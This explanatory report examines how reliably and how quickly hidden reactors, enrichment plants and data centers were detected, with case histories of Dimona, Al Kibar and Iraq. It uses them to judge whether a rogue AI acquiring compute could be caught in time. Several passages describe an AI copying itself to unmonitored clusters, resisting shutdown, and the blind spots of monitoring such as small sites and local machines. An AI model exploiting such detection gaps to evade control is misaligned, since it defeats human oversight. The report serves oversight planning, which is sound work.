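# How reliably hidden industrial and computing projects have been detected, and how long it took

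## How detection of a hidden project is measured

A covert project is a large effort whose operators hide its existence, location or purpose from those who would object. Governments have hidden reactors, uranium enrichment plants and weapons laboratories. Companies and criminals have hidden cryptocurrency mines, botnets (networks of computers controlled remotely by someone other than their owners) and stocks of AI chips. Outsiders found many of these projects, some early enough to stop them and others long after the work had ended.

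The record of how reliably and quickly hidden projects have been detected is relevant to a newer problem: whether anyone would notice in time if a rogue AI began gathering computers, money and factories. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of any human or organization.

Nobody has observed such an expansion from start to finish, and few institutions have prepared for one. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) says that defense planning is designed for states and human groups and has little to offer against a self-directed system that might be impossible to deter. Intuition is not a very good guide either. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the team behind the AI 2040 scenario had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Historical cases at least provide some evidence for checking such intuitions.

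Different cases resemble different parts of the problem. Botnets resemble a rogue AI that runs on other people's machines. Illegal cryptocurrency mines need power and cooling, as a secret data center would, and hidden nuclear plants are the closest recorded parallel to secret heavy industry. Some of these comparisons are inexact. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. AI chips, by contrast, exist in the millions and emit nothing more distinctive than heat.

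### The dates that matter

Few projects are discovered all at once. The table lists the terms for each stage and illustrates them with an invented case, a secret enrichment plant.

| Stage | Meaning | Invented case | Years since work began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Physical work begins | January 2010: digging starts | 0 |
| First suspicion | An outside party first holds evidence that points to the project, even if it misreads that evidence | January 2011: a foreign analyst sees the pit on a satellite image and files it as a mine | 1 |
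| Confirmation | An outside party concludes with high confidence what the project is and where | July 2014: a defector's documents settle the matter for the analyst's agency | 4.5 |
| Public exposure | The public learns of the project | January 2016: a newspaper prints the story | 6 |
| Response | Someone acts and the project stops | March 2016: the government closes the plant under threat of sanctions | 6.2 |
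| Goal | The project would have achieved its purpose | January 2017: enough material for a weapon | 7 |

Detection lag is the time between the start of physical work (or, for a botnet, the hijacking of the first machine) and detection. In this case, the lag is one year if detection means first suspicion and six years if it means public exposure. Both figures are correct, so a writer could make intelligence agencies look alert or slow by choosing between them. A lag therefore means little unless the writer states which kind of detection it measures.

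The detection time also depends on which event is chosen as the start. If officials had approved the plant in 2008, counting from their decision would add two years to every figure in the last column. Counting from the day the machines first ran would subtract several years from each figure.

The date of first suspicion is the hardest of these to establish, because people usually assign it in hindsight. The analyst in the example did not suspect anything. A colleague would go back to the old image and recognize the pit only after the project was confirmed, and a historian without access to the agency's files might never learn that the image existed. Public exposure is easy to date, but it can come years after confirmation when an agency keeps its findings secret.

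### Warning time

A short lag helps little if the project is quick. Warning time runs from confirmation until the project reaches its goal or can no longer be stopped. For the invented plant, it is 30 months. Response time, which runs from confirmation to the action that stops the project, is 20 months, leaving 10 to spare. If outsiders confirmed a 13-month project after a year, the lag would be much shorter than the plant's, but they would have only one month to act.

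Nuclear inspectors have worked with a version of this idea for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their promises to use nuclear material peacefully. Under its safeguards, states declare their nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors verify the declarations with measurements, seals, cameras and visits. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines an undeclared facility as one that a state had a duty to report and did not, including sites still under construction.

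For each kind of material, the agency estimates a conversion time, the time a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form would take 7 to 10 days. The same materials in spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. The estimates assume that every facility the state needs has already been built and tested, so they are close to the shortest possible times. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a rule from an older edition of the agency's glossary that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. In practice, according to Baker, routine inspections take place every one, three or twelve months depending on the material, a schedule that critics call outdated because modern equipment enriches uranium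 much faster.

This timetable covers material that a state has declared. Nothing so regular exists for secret plants.

The end point is harder to fix for AI. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) ask that warning be "early", meaning before a violator gains any meaningful advantage, and "reliable", meaning that detection is very likely. The violator they consider is a state with a secret data center. A rogue AI could pass a point of no return much sooner, and without building anything. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers systems able to acquire computers, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts at shutdown. Some might spread widely and do little harm, but shutting down a catastrophically dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult, because it would be hard to verify that no copies remained.

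Warning time can be measured against two deadlines. The first is when nobody can remove every copy of the system any more, and the second is when nobody can stop it from building up industrial power. A discovery that comes after the first deadline may still come before the second, so any estimate of warning time needs a stated deadline.

### Signatures and the people who watch for them

A signature is an observable trace of a project. The main kinds are construction, heat and power use, purchases, emissions, network traffic, and people talking about the project.

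Intelligence agencies look for construction with satellites, and outside researchers now do the same with commercial images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats the images as an independent check on building permits and company statements. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* covers the mapping work of the research group Epoch AI. The group cautions that sites below 100 megawatts attract less reporting and could together hold a great deal of computing. It also notes that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it. This affects how a detection is dated, because confirming a project requires knowing what it is as well as where it is.

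The chance of detection also depends on the stage of the project. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a large data center on the seabed might go completely unnoticed while it was running. It would be much more likely to be detected during construction or maintenance, if someone was watching the cable-laying ships and fabrication yards.

A data center's heat and power use depend heavily on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Ten thousand of these chips draw about 10 megawatts around the clock, and the building that holds them needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a structure of some 2,000 square meters. A thousand chips need only the sort of cooling equipment found on hospitals and hotels, and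 a hundred fit in a 12-meter container. In the one test the paper relies on, software that classified satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones, even though none had been deliberately concealed. The paper does not rule out that an operator who tried to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could keep it secret.

Utilities observe the same sites through their meters. A data center's load is high and steady day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power after dark. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads, so a utility that notices a constant 10 megawatts still has to find out what the customer uses it for.

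Purchases leave records with suppliers, customs officers and banks. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports of AI chips that far exceed what a region's declared data centers could use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centers also contain many other specialized parts, whose suppliers' records could reveal a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15 percent of the chips.

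Emissions have mattered most in the nuclear cases. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and test the cloths for particles of nuclear material, and a worldwide network of about 300 stations picks up sound waves and airborne particles from nuclear tests. These methods detect plants and explosions far better than finished weapons. The US National Academies judged that a secret weapons store would probably escape remote detection, because its radiation can be detected only within about 100 meters, even without shielding.

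Security firms and cloud providers are in the best position to see network traffic. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 interviews with specialists to list 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. The interviewees had most confidence in tracking traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, reasoning that an AI agent has to contact one of them each time it needs a model's output. This reasoning doesn't apply to a system that has copied itself onto its own machines. According to *The Closing Window*, a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster. Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders can see less as agents move to local machines, and they rate the feasibility of detecting replication across infrastructure as low unless regulators gain access to private data.

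The people involved in a hidden project can also expose it. Spies recruit them, inspectors interview them and journalists publish what they reveal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts both whistleblowers and unintentional leaks as useful human sources. Splitting a project into small pieces weakens its physical traces but tends to involve more people. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a developer who hides a large training run in clusters of 16 chips needs around 130 separate hosts, and each host adds to the number of people who know about it. A rogue AI that needed few human helpers would avoid much of this exposure.

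Inspectors depend on several of the other watchers. Baker found that the IAEA learns of suspect sites mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, because it has no comprehensive process of its own for finding them. The agencies also need the inspectors, because other governments may doubt a document from a rival's spies, and an inspector's finding carries more weight. This exchange can account for part of the time between confirmation and response.

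### The detection rate

All this watching can be boiled down to one number. The detection rate, *h*, also called the hazard rate, is the chance per unit of time that a project still hidden is found. If *h* stays constant, the share of projects still hidden shrinks by the same proportion in every period, and the probability that outsiders have found a given project by time *t* is

P(found by time *t*) = 1 − exp(−*ht*)

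Suppose *h* is 0.3 a year. The probability of discovery is then 26 percent within one year, 45 percent within two, 78 percent within five and 95 percent within ten. The first figure is below 30 percent because the rate applies only to projects that are still hidden, and their number falls during the year. The median lag, the time at which the probability reaches one half, is ln 2 divided by *h*, or about 2.3 years.

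The formula also gives the rate needed to meet a detection target. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* calculates how many random inspections would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site of a covert network within two years. To meet that target, a constant rate would have to be about 1.5 a year, five times the rate in the example. The median lag would then be between five and six months.

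Detection rates can be added when watchers work independently. If an intelligence agency would find a certain kind of project at a rate of 0.2 a year and a utility at 0.1, their combined rate is 0.3 a year. Real watchers are seldom fully independent, since they read the same news and one agency's tip often sets off another's search. The rate, *h*, also depends on what counts as detection, and will be higher for first suspicion than for confirmation.

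Assuming that *h* is constant is a simplification, and a poor one for some projects. It implies that a plant that has stayed secret for ten years is as likely to be discovered in the next year as one that opened last month. But the seabed data center would be easiest to detect during construction, while a project that keeps growing should become easier to find. A constant rate is still a reasonable first summary when there are few cases and their dates are uncertain.

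A worse problem is that the record omits projects nobody ever found. Baker credits the strongest system of nuclear safeguards with zero known major failures, but a project that evaded those safeguards completely would not be counted. The omission also makes detection lags look shorter than they are, so any estimate of *h* needs a correction for undiscovered projects. If a group of projects all began ten years ago and had a true detection rate of 0.05 a year, about 61 percent of them would still be secret today. A historian who knew only of the projects that outsiders had found would calculate a median lag of 4.4 years, while the true median would be almost 14.

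## Two hidden reactors: Dimona and Al Kibar

Israel began building a secret reactor in the Negev desert in about 1958, and Syria began one beside the Euphrates in 2001. Both had a foreign government's help, and both chose a type of reactor that is good at making plutonium. It runs on natural uranium and turns part of it into plutonium. A chemical plant must then separate the plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing, before it can go into a bomb.

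American agencies had clues to both projects from around the time construction began. They confirmed the Israeli reactor, near the town of Dimona, in December 1960 and the Syrian one, at Al Kibar, in the spring of 2007. Israel kept its reactor and had nuclear weapons by 1967. Israeli aircraft destroyed Al Kibar before it began operating.

### Clues to Dimona, 1955 to 1960

*The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) presents declassified files that show what American officials knew about Dimona in each year. The project started in 1955, when Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion asked Shimon Peres, who ran the Defense Ministry, to study whether Israel could build the means to make nuclear explosives. Peres wanted a foreign supplier to provide everything Israel needed. The United States would supply a reactor that could make plutonium only if Israel accepted strict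 safeguards, so Israel turned to France, and the two governments signed a secret agreement in October 1957.

Israel also accepted a one-megawatt American research reactor, which it built openly at Soreq. The reactor was too small to be useful for weapons, but it gave Israel an innocent explanation for much of the nuclear activity that foreigners might notice.

The date digging began at Dimona is uncertain. In July 1960 an Israeli oil executive estimated that it had begun about two years earlier, and an American professor who visited that autumn thought it was closer to three. Most of the evidence fits a start in the first half of 1958.

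The first clues date from the spring of 1958. In March the State Department asked its embassy in Tel Aviv for an urgent report on Israeli atomic work, citing a newspaper story about cooperation with France. An embassy official went to see Ernst Bergmann, the chairman of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission. Bergmann dismissed the story but mentioned plans for an "experimental nuclear reactor" within two and a half years. American analysts assumed he meant Soreq. The State Department filed the report under general research instead of nuclear energy, where a specialist would have looked for it.

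American U-2 spy planes may have photographed the excavation the same year. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic center, recalled that interpreters judged it a "probable" nuclear site. The center's director then showed the pictures to President Eisenhower and to Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and neither reacted. Cohen and Burr treat this story cautiously and are still unsure how much the photographs revealed and whether they reached the analysts who needed them.

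In February 1959 Norway agreed to sell Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Norwegian diplomats told an American atomic energy official about the sale that June, without giving the quantity. An American diplomat in Oslo sent a record of the conversation to Washington, but senior officials did not see it until December 1960. The British government also knew about the sale, because the heavy water came from British stocks, but did not tell the Americans.

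By 1960 embassy staff had seen the site. During a helicopter tour someone asked what the big construction site was, and their host, a Treasury official named Addy Cohen, said it was a textile plant. Decades later, Cohen said he had made this up on the spot. Other Israeli officials told Americans that the site was for metallurgical research, a weather station or part of a new university. Another official, Eliezer Preminger, came much closer to the truth when he called it a military installation and suggested that the embassy's military attaché look into it.

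A secondhand tip finally started an investigation. In late July 1960, an employee of the American company that had installed the Soreq reactor told the embassy that, according to the oil executive, French workers were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba. Washington gave the tip routine priority and did not send questions to its embassies until October. In Paris, an official of the French atomic energy commission flatly denied that the commission was helping Israel build a power reactor. This was technically true, since Dimona was not meant to produce electricity.

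After that, the evidence mounted quickly. American and British attachés photographed the site, where the reactor's dome was in plain view. Henry Gomberg, a professor of nuclear engineering who had been advising the Israelis on training, reported that they were preparing far more specialists than their declared program needed. His guide had also been distressed when someone at one institute mentioned that a laboratory there expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium.

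On December 8, American intelligence agencies formally concluded that Israel was building a reactor complex and that plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose." Newspapers reported the story within two weeks.

### Why the discovery was late

The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, whose members came from several American agencies, drafted a post-mortem in January 1961. The committee concluded that the agencies could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year earlier if they had properly interpreted the information they already had. Important reports had gone astray between offices, and nobody had put them together.

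Bergmann's remark about an experimental reactor was weak evidence of a hidden one, because he could have meant the reactor Israel was building at Soreq. The report of heavy water was much stronger evidence, because the Soreq reactor used ordinary water. An analyst who had both reports would have had reason to ask which reactor Bergmann meant, but the heavy water report was lost.

John Hadden, the CIA's station chief in Tel Aviv from 1964 to 1968, told Cohen that colleagues sympathetic to Israel had deliberately held information back. Other officials believed that Eisenhower knew and chose not to interfere. These accounts rest on memories recorded long afterwards, and misfiling and low priorities are enough to explain the delays documented in the files. But the official explanation may be correct and still incomplete, because the post-mortem does not refer explicitly to the U-2 flights and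 more than a hundred related documents remained classified in 2015.

The delay probably mattered. Cohen and Burr argue that if Washington had found out about the project a year or two earlier, it could have pressed France and Norway to withdraw, and the project might not have survived. Other countries' agencies did no better, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*. As late as 1985, West Germany's foreign intelligence service told a minister that it had not yet found proof of Israeli nuclear weapons.

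### What visits to Dimona found

After Israel admitted to the reactor, the dispute was over its purpose. Ben-Gurion told parliament that it was exclusively peaceful. Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about whether the site would include a reprocessing plant, which would have been strong evidence of a weapons program. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, describe a report from December 1960, the month of the discovery, in which the joint committee correctly stated that the site would include one. All the later American assessments that Burr and Cohen know of treated the question as open until the late 1960s.

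*Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, by Cohen and Burr, recounts that Ben-Gurion refused to admit the IAEA and that President Kennedy insisted on periodic visits. American inspectors who went to Dimona on January 30, 1965 found a disorganized site and low morale among the senior staff, but no weapons-related activity, according to documents that the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces. But by then Israel had secretly bought 80 to 100 tons of uranium concentrate from Argentina, which no inspector could have learned by touring the reactor.

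The agencies' estimates were no more alarming than the visits. In 1964 they wrongly judged that Israeli leaders had "probably" not yet decided to build nuclear weapons (Burr, 2012, *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*). Israel assembled its first devices on the eve of the June 1967 war, according to an essay on the history site Bunk. Seven years later, in the Ford administration's *Special National Intelligence Estimate Prospects for Further Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1974), American analysts wrote that they believed Israel had already produced weapons.

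### Al Kibar, from contacts to photographs

In the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), unnamed officials described how their agencies learned who was involved before they found the site. Information acquired in 2001 clarified older reports and showed that North Korean nuclear specialists had probably been working with senior Syrians since 1997. Construction of the reactor probably also began in 2001. By 2003, analysts judged that the contacts probably concerned nuclear work, but they did not know what the two countries were working on or where.

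In 2005, US intelligence agencies received indications of a joint project between Syria and North Korea in the Deir ez-Zor region of eastern Syria. They searched satellite images of the area and found a large building under construction near the Euphrates, but could not identify it.

The Syrians built the Al Kibar reactor in a canyon, behind an earth bank that blocked the view from below. After finishing the main hall, they added thin outer walls and a light roof, which hid a profile much like that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Pipes carried cooling water from the river to an underground tank. The only good satellite images in the American archive showed the building with its exterior complete. Analysts could not see any of the usual signs of a reactor, such as heavy ventilation, a large electricity supply or a cooling system.

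In the spring of 2007, American agencies acquired dozens of handheld photographs of the building's interior and exterior, which confirmed that it was a reactor. Some were taken before the outer walls went up. They showed a steel liner for the reactor vessel, and tubes for fuel and control rods arranged like those at Yongbyon. Analysts checked that the photographs were of the building in the desert by matching its windows, doors and wall openings with satellite images.

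The officials refused to say who had taken the photographs or which country's intelligence service had obtained them, though they said they had exchanged information on the site with foreign partners. How Israel discovered the site is harder to trace. Israel did not publicly admit to the strike until March 2018 (IAEA, 2025).

### How close the reactor came to running

Workers finished the pipeline and pump house in early August 2007. American analysts believed the reactor could have started at any time after that, although weeks or months of further testing were likely. The Americans had been considering diplomacy backed by a threat of force to ensure that the reactor never operated. Israel decided on its own to bomb it, and did so on September 6, before the Syrians had loaded any fuel.

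While a power plant is under construction, the visible work that remains gives some notice of when it will open. At Al Kibar, that work was finished about a month before the strike, so satellites could no longer warn that the reactor was about to start. One official explained that, with nothing left to observe from outside, the agencies had to assume the operators could "throw the switch at any time."

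### What inspectors established later

Syria demolished and buried the ruins within seven weeks of the attack. The IAEA's director general told its board of the allegation in June 2008, nine months after the strike, and inspectors visited later that month. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the IAEA regretted that nobody had given it the information in time. The American officials said they had kept quiet because publicity might have pushed Syria to retaliate.

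The inspectors found particles of processed natural uranium, graphite and stainless steel in their samples. Syria said the building had been a missile facility and the uranium came from the Israeli bombs, but the shape and distribution of the particles made the bombs an unlikely source. The water system was also hard to reconcile with a missile facility. Its pumps could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor, and a return pipe ran to the river. Syria said the pumps served a water treatment plant five kilometers away, but the system was connected to that plant only after the bombing.

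Syria's purchases also provided evidence. Between 2002 and 2006 its atomic energy commission bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. The commission said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. After the strike the commission stopped the remaining deliveries. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

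Confirmation took another 15 years. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in and excavated the site. In September 2026 the IAEA confirmed that the site had been a reactor under construction and that Syria had manufactured fuel for it, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). The agency also verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a connected location, 55 of them in fuel rods.

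IAEA director general Rafael Grossi says in ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026) that inspectors had to tear down walls to reach the uranium. The IAEA learned of this store from a Syrian letter in July 2026, almost 19 years after the strike. Israel and the United States had been watching it closely for two years, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). Unused fuel needs no cooling water or pumps, so a hidden stock of it is much harder to notice than a reactor.

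### Seeing a building and knowing what it is

Both reactor buildings were visible from outside. The dome at Dimona appears in photographs that attachés took in 1960, when the site was still officially described as a textile plant. At Al Kibar, the IAEA later measured the building in commercial satellite images from 2001 to 2007 and found that its dimensions were comparable to those of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. Outsiders could have bought such images and made the same measurements before the strike, but they would have needed a reason to compare an unremarkable building in the Syrian desert with Yongbyon.

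In both cases, that reason came from people. The Americans got their hypothesis from the oil executive's story in July 1960 and confirmed it in little more than four months, even at routine priority. If Brugioni's memory is right, they had by then had pictures of the site for about two years. At Al Kibar, the photographs from inside arrived one to two years after the building was found on satellite images.

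The absence of expected signs can also mislead. When the United States published its evidence in 2008, Assad asked whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site without anti-aircraft guns, in the open where satellites could see it (Associated Press, 2008). The question is fair, but anyone who saw air defenses in the images would have known the building was important.

In 2007, the American officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor and medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it. They also believed that its plutonium was for weapons, but with low confidence, because they had not found a reprocessing plant or any work on a bomb. In 2026, an IAEA report found that one of three sites connected with the reactor was for "planned reprocessing activities," according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*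 (2026). *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that even then Grossi said the old government's intentions "cannot be judged."

The date of confirmation depends on what observers had to confirm. The United States identified a reactor at Dimona in 1960 but did not become confident that Israel had nuclear weapons until the 1970s. In the figures below, confirmation means the point when American agencies concluded with high confidence that a site was a reactor.

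### Lag and warning time

| | Dimona | Al Kibar |
|---|---|---|
| Start of construction | First half of 1958 | 2001 |
| First suspicion | April 1958, Bergmann's remark | 2001 at the latest, contacts with North Korea |
| Confirmation | December 1960 | Spring 2007 |
| Public exposure | December 1960 | September 2007 (strike), April 2008 (evidence) |
| Lag from start to confirmation | 2.5 to 3 years | About 6 years |
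| Warning time before the reactor could make plutonium | 1 to 4 years, by the estimate of 1960 | 2 to 9 months |
| Warning time before a first weapon | About 6.5 years | Unknown |
| Response time | Nobody stopped it | 3 to 6 months |

The lag to first suspicion is close to zero in both columns, but this makes detection look better than it was, because nobody in Washington could have named either site on these dates. The range for Al Kibar's start-up is wide because the officials dated the photographs only to a season and said that "weeks and possibly months" of tests remained.

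American agencies took about twice as long to confirm Al Kibar as Dimona, despite nearly half a century of progress in satellites. This is weak evidence that hiding had become easier, since two cases cannot establish a trend and Syria put far more effort into disguising its building. The longer delay also did not lead to a worse result for those who wanted the project stopped. Israel was willing to bomb Al Kibar within months of its identification. There were still years left to stop Dimona when it was identified, but the Eisenhower administration had only weeks left in office and largely limited itself to asking questions and encouraging Israel to accept inspection.

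Six and a half years may also overstate the useful warning at Dimona. If Cohen and Burr are right that the project was fragile mainly in its first year or two, when France and Norway could still have backed out, much of the chance to end it was gone by December 1960. Kennedy's later struggle with Israel over Dimona suggests that he still thought it could be contained, so the useful warning was somewhere between almost nothing and six and a half years.

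## Hidden uranium enrichment in Iraq, Iran and North Korea

Israel and Syria both chose plutonium, which takes a reactor to make. A bomb can also use highly enriched uranium, which a state can produce without a reactor hall or a supply of cooling water. Iraq, Iran and North Korea all built enrichment plants in secret. Some were enormous and others could have passed for warehouses, so they help to show how much a project's size affects whether anyone finds it.

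Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapon designers generally want about 90 percent. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so a plant must separate them by their slight difference in weight. In electromagnetic separation, a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms follow a tighter curve. In a gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder presses the heavier molecules of a uranium gas toward its wall. One machine of either kind does very little separation, so a plant needs many.

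### How much space and power a plant needs

The best figures for an electromagnetic enrichment plant come from the one Iraq was building at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, before the 1991 Gulf War. Davis and Kay, who inspected Iraq's program after the war, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the finished plant could have produced enough enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year. *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) considers a hypothetical plant with 1,000 centrifuges of a Pakistani design.

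| | Electromagnetic separation (Tarmiya, as designed) | Centrifuges (1,000 machines) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium per year | 15 to 30 kg | 25 kg |
| Floor area | 9,600 square meters for the main hall alone | 500 to 1,000 square meters |
| Power | About 130 megawatts | About 0.2 megawatts |

The floor area for centrifuges is a range because Habib allows half a square meter per machine, while Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs, allows one square meter. The power figure for Tarmiya is the capacity of the transformers beside the main hall, which may be more than the plant would have drawn. Still, it is roughly 600 times the power figure for the centrifuge plant. The centrifuge plant would use about as much electricity as 200 AI chips. That is a fiftieth of 10 megawatts, the level above which satellite software reliably recognized data centers.

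Centrifuge plants also give off little heat because they use little power. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) estimate in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that a typical centrifuge plant uses 160 watts per square meter, comparable to a restaurant or canteen. Plants that used gaseous diffusion, an older method that needs hundreds or thousands of large compressors, consumed about 10,000 watts per square meter.

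### Kemp's argument

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, has argued that governments can't count on preventing or finding small centrifuge plants. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. He concluded that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials. A plant that made one bomb's worth of uranium a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million, according to a passage quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025).

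Such a plant may be hard to detect because each of its signatures is weak. From above, it looks like any other light-industrial building, and its heat does not set it apart. Most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in and very little uranium gas leaks out. Wood and colleagues estimated that nobody could detect the traces from more than a few kilometers away, which makes them useless for finding a plant in an unknown location. Habib reached a similar conclusion about the electromagnetic radiation from the centrifuges' motors. The US National Security Agency also used software to search intercepted signals for the sound of centrifuges, but it had found "no convincing evidence," according to an internal newsletter that The Intercept published as *Nuclear Sleuthing*.

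Centrifuge plants depend on other plants to convert uranium into the gas they use. Kemp's *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (2008) suggested that conversion plants might be easier to find than centrifuge plants, because escaping gas forms particles that drift through the air. But Kemp's *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) reported that nobody had yet deployed a robust system for detecting secret nuclear work in this way, and attributed this to costs, weak detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about the signals. A state that already has a stock of the gas can also do without a conversion plant for a while.

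Another reply to Kemp is that states have rarely built centrifuges without foreign help, though he says they could. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for a European enrichment company, and later sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. Buyers of foreign equipment leave records and depend on sellers who may talk. Kemp could answer that a more careful state would build its own machines, but impatience and limited skills seem to have kept most governments from doing so.

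A small plant that produces one bomb's worth a year also has to stay secret for years to produce an arsenal, which raises its risk of detection. Iran Watch treats that risk as the product of conspicuousness and duration, since each day brings some chance that an insider will inform on the project or someone will make a mistake. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, called Kemp's article well researched but doubted that it would settle whether governments should restrict technology or work on the motives of states that want weapons.

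Kemp's case about remote sensors is strong, but it is weaker as a prediction that secret plants will stay secret, because they can also be found in other ways.

### Iraq's electromagnetic program

Iraq's program was large, which made it harder to hide. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, the government turned to enrichment, and in 1982 its scientists began work on electromagnetic separation at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. Davis and Kay estimated that the nuclear program as a whole employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and they put the value of its equipment and staff over the decade at $5 billion to $10 billion. A Yugoslav company constructed the buildings for a separation plant at Tarmiya, and the Iraqis used the plans to build a duplicate at Ash Sharqat, in the north. They began installing separators at Tarmiya in January 1990, and eight of a planned 70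 were running when the Gulf War began a year later.

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year throughout this period. Leslie Thorne, who had worked on the agency's Iraq team, wrote in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) that the facilities they inspected took up little more than a quarter of the site. The inspectors checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found it where it should be. The agency could request a special inspection of other places but had never done so in any country. According to Davis and Kay, there is no record of any government asking for one in Iraq or offering information to justify it. The agency also had a policy of not working with intelligence services. Iraq was therefore able to develop its separators at the site the inspectors were visiting.

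Intelligence agencies had less excuse for missing the program, because they already suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb. But they were looking for centrifuges. American analysts had dismissed the electromagnetic method as slow and inefficient, since the United States had abandoned it soon after using it for the Hiroshima bomb (Wisconsin Project, *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*). Iraqi engineers had improved the method with modern computer controls, and Iraq had idle hydroelectric dams, so efficiency mattered less. The method also used kinds of equipment that any research laboratory could buy. Iraq ordered the largest iron parts from Europe in rough form and finished them at home.

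At least one outsider guessed Iraq's plans correctly, according to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008). In 1979 an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and asked detailed questions about how a large magnet was built. Andre Gsponer, a physicist there who later co-wrote the 2008 paper, concluded that Iraq wanted such magnets to enrich uranium. He raised the danger in a paper for a 1980 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and mentioned Iraq specifically, but got little response. By this account, the first suspicion came about three years before the work at Tuwaitha began.

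Erkman and colleagues also argue that Western governments must have known about the program and let it continue because it was politically useful. The evidence for that is thin. Davis and Kay report that some experts still found the electromagnetic program hard to believe after inspectors had begun to uncover it, which is more consistent with a mistaken assumption than with a secret that everyone was keeping.

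The war exposed Tarmiya almost by accident. Allied planners had listed it as a possible centrifuge or missile plant, and early in the campaign an American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hauling equipment out of it, which convinced the Americans that the site was important. They destroyed Tarmiya and its twin in large air raids, still without knowing what either was for.

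Under the ceasefire, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. When the first team reached Tarmiya in May 1991, the Iraqis said the site was a factory for electrical transformers, but the inspectors noticed that its power supply was far too large for that. During their visit, an engineer fled Iraq and described an enormous electromagnetic enrichment project he had worked on. Manhattan Project veterans then studied the inspectors' photographs of the buildings, and reconnaissance images showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha.

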